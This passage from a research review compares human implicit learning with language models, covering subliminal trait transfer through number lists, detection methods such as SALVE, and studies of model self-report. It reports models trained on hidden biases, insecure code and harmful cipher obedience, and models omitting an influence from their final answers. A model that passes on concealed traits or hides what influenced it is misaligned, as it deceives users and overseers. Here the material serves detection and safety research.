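Jürß and Liò tested this on data from Draganov and colleagues, who had biased teacher models towards topics such as Catholicism or New York City and removed explicit references to those topics from the models' answers. The remaining text still passed the bias to student models, even ones from other model families. None of the filters the team tried could reliably detect it, even when given the bias to look for.

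Instead of judging answers individually, Jürß and Liò combined them. They turned each whole answer into an embedding, much as earlier researchers had done with single words, and calculated:

dataset signature = average of (embedding of the answer − embedding of an unbiased model's answer to the same prompt)

They then looked for the 20 terms closest to this signature in a large vocabulary. For one dataset biased towards Catholicism, the closest words included "compassion", "spirituality" and "religion".

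Averaging works because random variation cancels out while a slight lean shared by every answer remains. Suppose each answer leans towards religion by 0.05 units, and answers vary randomly with a standard deviation of 1 unit. The lean is invisible in a single answer. In the average of 10,000 answers, the random variation shrinks to 1 ÷ √10,000, or 0.01 units, so the lean is five times as large as the variation.

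When Jürß and Liò could compare the data with an unbiased copy of the teacher, the method flagged the correct bias in 97% of cases and wrongly flagged others in 7%. The correlation between the biases flagged and those present was 0.83, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. When they did not know the teacher, the correlation was 0.46. The method often finds a general category, such as religion, rather than the exact bias, and it cannot tell whether the teacher is for or against something. Every dataset was entirely biased, so bias may be harder to detect in a partly biased one.

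Hu and colleagues tried to recover the teacher's system prompt from number lists. They kept the student's weights fixed and searched for the prompt that made the lists most probable, whereas fine-tuning keeps the prompt fixed and adjusts the weights for the same purpose. They proved that, with unlimited and unfiltered data, no prompt makes the lists more probable than the one that produced them.

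Their method, SALVE, has three steps:

1. Gradient steps adjust 128 vectors that take the place of the system prompt, until the lists become as probable as possible.
2. The researchers ask the model to repeat its system prompt, which makes it put the vectors into words.
3. A search builds the wording one sentence at a time and keeps the versions that best predict the lists.

In 18 of 20 attempts, the recovered prompt named the teacher's favourite animal. One such prompt described an assistant with "a profound love for cats". An earlier method that also turns vectors into words succeeded in 17 of 20 attempts, while seven other methods failed every time. Someone who tried only those seven might have concluded the lists contained no trace of the animal.

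SALVE also recovered traits from lists that had barely changed the Llama students, so a student's failure to acquire a trait does not show that the data lack it. In another test, Hu and colleagues selected pairs of better and worse answers that would make a model flattering or malicious. For almost every student model, at least one of three recovered prompts clearly described the trait. Randomly chosen pairs almost always led to generic prompts, so the method does not find a trait in just any data.

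Cloud observed that even the model that wrote the numbers cannot identify which ones go with a trait. This shows how little the model can identify when asked directly, but it does not measure how much information the whole dataset contains. The prompts recovered by SALVE do not show that the numbers refer to cats in any ordinary sense, because SALVE depends on how a particular model's prompts affect its choice of digits.

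Experiments on networks strongly support the expectation that a failed test can miss a signal. In one respect this evidence is stronger than the evidence from people, because researchers put the trait into the teacher themselves and so know the right answer, whereas nobody can independently check what a person was aware of. The parallel is more than a resemblance, because the same statistics of weak signals apply to tests of people and of networks. In both cases, information can also be present without having an effect. People may recognise a display without using that knowledge to search faster, and a student may never acquire a trait that its dataset contains.

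### Judging striking new results

All 52 independent close replications of social priming failed, whereas several teams besides Cloud's have reproduced the transfer of animal preferences in subliminal learning. But many of these teams used the same small Qwen model and similar number lists. The more surprising claims, such as the transfer of a skill the student model never had, need independent replication more than the animal-preference result does.

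Defenders of social priming often explained failures by conditions that nobody had specified beforehand. Subliminal learning also depends on many conditions, including the LoRA rank, the learning rate and the system prompt, so its defenders could explain away almost any failure. Unlike in social priming, though, researchers can change each condition in a model and measure the effect. Hu and colleagues proposed that the usual training method was limiting what students learned, then changed the method and got a stronger effect.

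They also tried several learning rates and reported the one that changed behaviour the most. This is a reasonable way to look for an effect, but it exaggerates the effect's usual size, much as p-hacking does. A fair replication would fix the model, training settings, prompts and test questions in advance, or choose the settings on one set of runs and measure the effect on another.

Researchers also need to report failures. Several papers on subliminal learning do, describing cases where a preference for dolphins or giraffes did not transfer. Without such results, readers might think any preference can spread. But readers cannot tell from published papers how many other failures went unreported.

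In *Instruction-Tuned Models Locally Produce More Syntactic Overlap*, Eberstadt (2026) analysed human dialogues in which Blevins and colleagues had replaced one speaker's turns with replies from language models. All 16 models reused grammatical patterns from the previous turn, and models trained to follow instructions did so more than the people they replaced. However, a reply that contains more patterns has more chances to overlap with the previous turn. When Eberstadt held the number of patterns constant, the odds that instruction-trained models would reuse a pattern fell from 1.56 times to 0.60 times those of base models.

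Ma and Xu's comparison would be worth repeating with stricter methods. Researchers could predict which tasks will match human results, present the material in many orders, and compare the kinds of errors as well as the number of errors. They could also leave out the warning about a test and the feedback on each answer, which would make the tasks closer to incidental learning.

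## Where does the comparison between people and networks fail?

Psychologists and computer scientists use some of the same words for human and machine learning, which can lead people to conclusions that the facts don't support.

### A signal that nobody can unmask

The linguist Mark Liberman objected to the name "subliminal learning" in Language Log's *Like learning physics by watching Einstein do yoga* (July 2025). He called it "somewhat misleading" because psychologists use "subliminal" for stimuli that people could normally interpret but that fall below the threshold of conscious perception. Anyone can read the word "bomb" if it stays on the screen for a second. With the number lists, by contrast, the network receives every token in full, and a human reader would not see an owl however long they looked. The trait depends on what Zhao and Zhong call weak statistical patterns in the data.

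The long dispute over whether people really fail to see masked words has no bearing on whether a student model can pick up a trait from numbers. Someone could find a masked word by slowing down the film, but a developer cannot expect to find the trait by reading the numbers more carefully.

Artificial grammar learning is a closer human parallel, because the letters are visible and the pattern is spread across many strings. But anyone with enough strings and patience could work out the grammar, and everyone would find the same one. The pattern in a teacher model's numbers seems to affect only models that closely resemble the teacher.

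### What the loss counts

People who ignored one colour of shape in Turk-Browne's experiment did not learn its groups. It would be a mistake to conclude that a network will also overlook dull or irrelevant details. In ordinary fine-tuning, the loss adds up the surprise at every token of the response:

loss = −log P(first token) − log P(second token) − …

A person copying out a long list of numbers can daydream through the middle, but the training program counts every token in the loss. If a model gives the three tokens of a response probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.9, the loss is 0.69 + 1.61 + 0.11, or 2.41. Language models do have a component called attention, which controls how much each earlier token affects the next prediction, but it does not remove any token from the loss.

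A network's nearest equivalent to ignoring something is the developer's choice of which tokens count towards the training loss. Fine-tuning usually leaves out the user's messages, and this can affect what a model later reports about itself. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained nine models to obey harmful requests written in cipher, then used an add-on to make them describe their own behaviour. The descriptions revealed the obedience in seven of the nine models but did not mention the ciphers. The team's explanation is that the ciphers' names appeared only in the users' messages, which the models never had to predict. Those messages still influenced the models' activations, so leaving text out of the loss does not hide it from the model.

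### An exact copy of one person

In the number experiments, the teacher and the student start as the same model. No two people are that alike. Even identical twins have different experiences and different connections between their brain cells.

Suppose a machine could make an exact copy of a woman called Anna, including every connection in her brain. The copy sleeps for a month while Anna comes to love owls. Anna then writes thousands of lists of numbers, and the copy studies them until she can predict the next digit fairly well. Would the copy start to love owls too?

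The shared-start theorem makes this less absurd than it sounds but does not imply that she would. The theorem assumes that the learner adjusts each weight according to that weight's own slope. Park (2026), in *Position*, argues that a brain cannot learn this way because storing a slope for every connection would take more resources than any organism has. Anna's month with owls also might not change which digits she writes, and the effect depends on that change.

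If the learner were a stranger called Ben instead of a copy of Anna, his brain would be connected differently from hers. There would then be no reason to expect the changes that help him predict her digits to affect how he feels about owls.

People pick up attitudes from others through smiles, scowls and choices, which mean much the same to most onlookers. Nobody picks up a hobby by reading a friend's phone numbers, but that is not evidence against subliminal learning in models. Subliminal learning in models is also no reason to worry that people absorb prejudices from a stranger's spreadsheets.

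Hidden transmission can occur between models that don't share a starting point. Draganov's filtered text passed biases to other model families, but it still favoured words related to those biases, so it is closer to human implicit learning than the number lists are.

### Thirty sentences and ten thousand lists

In Bargh's experiment, students unscrambled 30 sentences once. Blank and colleagues trained each student model on 10,000 lists. If each list contains ten numbers, a person reading one number a second would need almost 28 hours to read them all. The influence of a masked word's meaning fades within about a tenth of a second, whereas the changes fine-tuning makes to a model's weights last until someone trains it again.

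We therefore can't use the failure of 52 independent replications of social priming to judge how strongly training can change a model. A fine-tuned model's 91% preference for cats also doesn't make it more likely that words about old age slow people down.

More exposure would not necessarily make the human effects stronger. Five weeks of hidden messages on self-help tapes had no effect, whereas people in Lewicki's experiment learned from thousands of trials in which they could see everything. Long practice with visible material is a better comparison for fine-tuning than a brief prime.

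### Primes and prompts, conditioning and training

Prompting is temporary like priming, and training can last like conditioning, but a prompt doesn't fade the way a prime does. It stays in the conversation, and the model can use it again for every token it writes. Many prompts are also plain instructions. Telling a model "you love owls", for example, is more like giving an actor a part than flashing a word at someone.

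Conditioning and training differ too. People's liking for a brand seems to depend on what they remember and believe about the pairing, whereas fine-tuning can change a model even if it can't recall any training examples. A prompt used in training can also change what the model learns from the examples that follow it, as an inoculation prompt does.

A prompt does resemble a prime in one way, as it can influence a model without any acknowledgment in the output. *Did the Model Use That?* (2026) tested eleven leading models on questions that included a user's suggested answer. When the suggestion influenced the answer, the outputs of nine models acknowledged its influence only 1% to 31% of the time.

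This resembles Nisbett and Wilson's finding that people often do not know what influenced them, but the cause may be different. The paper also reports results for a model trained to acknowledge such influences in its written reasoning. Its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy when the suggestion mattered and when it didn't) was 0.74 in the reasoning but 0.50, the same as guessing, in the final answer. The model had often identified the influence correctly and then left it out of its final answer. A final answer that doesn't mention an influence is therefore poor evidence that the model has no information about it.

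### Can models describe what training did to them?

Researchers don't agree on what corresponds to awareness in a language model. Their closest substitute is to train a model to have a disposition that is never named in the training data, then ask the model to describe it. Jan Betley and colleagues introduced this method in 2025. They trained one model on examples of choosing gambles over safe rewards, such as a 50% chance of a large sum over a smaller certain one, then asked it about its attitude to risk.

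Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, repeated the tests on openly available models. They asked questions such as "Do you write secure or insecure code?" and counted the answers that showed knowledge of the trained behaviour. A LoRA add-on of rank 1 in a single layer was enough to produce high scores:

- The model trained to take risks scored 100%.
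- The model trained to write insecure code scored 85%.
- Models trained to trick a person into saying a secret word scored 66% when the word was "ring" and 56% when it was "spring".

A model could pass many of these tests by guessing one word correctly. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, made a correct guess much harder by asking for numbers. They invented 100 characters, each with five random preferences. Macbeth, for example, was shopping for a flat and gave each feature a weight between −100 and 100. Suppose he gives natural light a weight of 100 and high ceilings −50, and each feature is scored from 0 to 1. A flat with 0.6 for light and 0.8 for ceilings gets 60 − 40 = 20 points. One with 0.5 for light and 0.2 for ceilings gets 50 − 10 = 40, so he chooses the second.

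They fine-tuned GPT-4o and a smaller version on 5,000 such choices, 50 for each character, without stating the weights. The models then made new choices and, in separate conversations where they could not see those choices, reported how much weight they gave each feature. The reported weights correlated with the weights implied by the choices at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for the smaller model. The original models' reports correlated with the same weights at only 0.10 and −0.01, so common sense cannot explain the result. After practice at reporting other characters' weights, the correlations rose to about 0.75, compared with about 0.80 for the best result from people in a similar task.

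In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) tracked Qwen3-32B's choices and reports during training. Early on, its choices already correlated with the intended preferences at 0.82, but its reports correlated with its choices at only 0.25. Later in training, these correlations rose to 0.92 and 0.83. Smaller models in the same family learned to choose according to the intended preferences but never to report accurately.

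In the early stage, the model performs well but gives poor reports, which looks like implicit learning. However, when the researchers let the model reason before answering, its reports stayed fairly accurate throughout training. The gap between performance and reports may therefore come from an insensitive awareness test, an objection Shanks and St. John also raised to experiments on people.

Models can also report a harmful disposition. Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026), in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, fine-tuned three sizes of GPT-4.1 on wrong trivia answers or insecure code, then retrained them on good answers. They scored the models' most harmful answers and asked the models to rate themselves on scales such as good or evil. Both scores run from 0 to 1, and these are averages over the three sizes:

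| Stage of training | Measured harmfulness | Self-rating |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 0.07 | 0.04 |
| After wrong trivia answers | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| After retraining on correct trivia answers | 0.43 | 0.14 |
| After insecure code | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| After retraining on secure code | 0.24 | 0.23 |

Across 15 models, self-rated and measured harmfulness had a rank correlation of 0.79. But after retraining on correct trivia answers, the two smaller models remained much more harmful than their self-ratings suggested. The trivia result also has another possible explanation. A model that has learned to answer questions wrongly might call itself unhelpful only because "helpful" used to be the right answer. This objection applies less to the insecure-code models.

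### Do accurate reports show self-knowledge?

A simple mechanism could explain some of the reports models give about themselves. Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, found that fine-tuning a model on safe or risky choices mostly amounted to adding one steering vector. The vector for safe choices was close to words such as "cautious". Such a vector could make a model choose cautiously and make it more likely to say "cautious" when asked about itself, without the model examining its choices.

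Bozoukov and colleagues also reproduced the reports about insecure code with a single vector. That vector was nearly unrelated to the vectors for risk, which is evidence against a general ability to monitor oneself. A single vector is a less convincing explanation of the results from Plunkett and colleagues, which involved 500 random weights. But Plunkett and colleagues acknowledge that learning the preferences may also have taught the models to report them without introspection.

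Atkinson and colleagues therefore distinguish a faithful report, which is accurate, from a grounded one, which is caused by the process it describes. They trained 32 pairs of models that made equally good choices but differed in how accurately they reported their preferences. They measured how far the same parts of the LoRA add-on contributed to both choosing and reporting. The similarity averaged 0.34 in the accurate reporters and 0.08 in the others. The two groups overlapped, so the measure cannot establish whether any one model's report is grounded. An accurate model with a low score might be what the researchers call a "correct confabulator", a model whose report is accurate but not caused by the process it describes.

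The strongest evidence against self-knowledge comes from models without a specially trained disposition. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) asked 12 models to predict how often they would behave in certain ways, such as abandoning a correct answer under pressure. Across nine kinds of behaviour, the average correlation between the predictions and what the models did was 0.04. Showing the models the exact test questions raised it to 0.24, but asking what "capable AI agents in general" would do worked just as well, at 0.28. Averaging other models' predictions about themselves worked better still, at 0.35. Naming the model in the question mainly made its answers more flattering.

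These results are compatible with Plunkett's. A model may be able to report a preference that recent training has strengthened, yet be unable to estimate how often it will behave in a certain way across many situations. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that no single pass through the network contains such a rate for the model to report. They also found that training a model on records of its own behaviour changed that behaviour, so its predictions partly described how it behaved before the training.

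A model's statements about itself can also be habits of speech. *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) measured how likely a small model was to complete "As an AI language model, I don't have…" with words about inner experience. The probability stayed near zero through four trillion tokens of initial training, then rose about 200-fold during fine-tuning on 0.65 billion tokens. Developers may have trained a model to deny having feelings, so its denial is no better evidence than a claim to have them.

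A model may also have trained behaviours that it does not report. The models that Shenoy and colleagues tested described their trained behaviours less than 10% of the time when simply asked. An add-on trained to elicit these descriptions raised the rate to between 38% and 77%, depending on the model's size. But Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026) found in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* that the add-on also produced false reports, consistently naming the wrong behaviours in place of some that it missed. Their own version detected all seven behaviours they tested and roughly halved the rate of false reports.

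Some effects of training do not appear in a model's stated preferences. In experiments by Amjith and colleagues, students of owl-hating teachers never named the owl as their favourite animal, but their internal representations of unrelated pictures moved towards owls about as much as those of students of owl-loving teachers.

### What would count as introspection?

Part of the disagreement is about definitions. *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025), by Iulia Comșa and Murray Shanahan, proposes that a model introspects if it accurately describes an internal state and that state helped cause the description. In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) argue that this is too broad, because a person who reads a thermometer and concludes that she has a fever would count as introspecting. They require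 the model to have a way of learning about itself that is more reliable than any an outsider could use with the same amount of computation.

Researchers tested this with temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's choice of words is. Models asked to write a crazy sentence nearly always rated their temperature as high, whatever it really was. A model was also no better at judging its own temperature than other models were at judging it.

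Other experiments have found such an advantage. In work that *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reviews, a model trained to predict its own behaviour did so better than a second model trained on records of that behaviour. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) reports that leading models have privileged access to their own behaviour, though the ability varies between tasks. Researchers have also added a concept to a model's activations and asked the model whether it detected a change. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that models can sometimes answer correctly about their internal states. *Agentic Large Language Models* calls the overall evidence mixed.

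Even people might not meet the stricter definition. If Nisbett and Wilson are right, people often explain their own choices with the same theories an onlooker would use. It would be unfair to deny that models have self-knowledge for doing the same, but a model that matches people on such a test might only have a good theory of how AI systems behave. None of these tests shows whether a model is aware of anything, so nobody can yet say whether its learning is implicit under the strong definition.

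### The case for the comparison

Park makes the best case on the other side. He argues that training a language model resembles the formation of implicit memory, the kind behind habits and skills, in four ways:

- Change is gradual. A habit takes many repetitions, and one training example barely alters a model.
- Learning is distributed. Many brain cells or many weights take part in each piece of it.
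- Errors drive it. The brain strengthens or weakens connections when a reward differs from what it expected, and training adjusts weights when a prediction is wrong.
- The result is automatic. A familiar cue produces a response without the learner recalling a past episode.

Conscious memory for events differs on each point, since people can remember a single dinner for years. The comparison also makes it reasonable to expect that a model will absorb a trait gradually as it trains. Zhao and Zhong found something like this in subliminal learning, where student models first shifted broadly towards many traits and only later towards more specific ones.

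The four features describe how a system changes, not whether it is aware of what it has learned. Nearly any program that learns by small corrections has most of these features, including programs too simple to have a preference. People and models also learn from different kinds of error. A human habit depends on reward, while ordinary fine-tuning corrects a model towards whatever token comes next in the training text, useful or not. Park himself points out that models see more text than a person could read in a lifetime. Other researchers disagree about which kind of memory models resemble, and compare them instead to the slow-learning outer layer of the brain that stores general knowledge.

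Psychology's methods may be more useful here than its findings. In *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025) recommend studying a model as psychologists study a mind they cannot observe directly, through its patterns of error, similarity judgements and hidden associations. They also recommend starting from the problem the system has to solve. A model trained to predict text should do better when the right answer is a common string, even in a task where how common it is makes no difference to the answer. GPT-4 counted the letters in a list correctly 97% of the time when the answer was 30, but only 17% of the time when it was 29, a number that people write less often.

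That prediction came from what the network was trained to do, without any assumption that it counts the way people do. A word-association test calls for the same caution. It can reveal that a model links women's names with the home even when its answers don't state the link, but it cannot show that the model has an unconscious prejudice. Blandfort and Pawar's question about AI agents in general serves as a control, like the untrained group in a grammar experiment. It shows how well a model could do without knowing anything about itself in particular.
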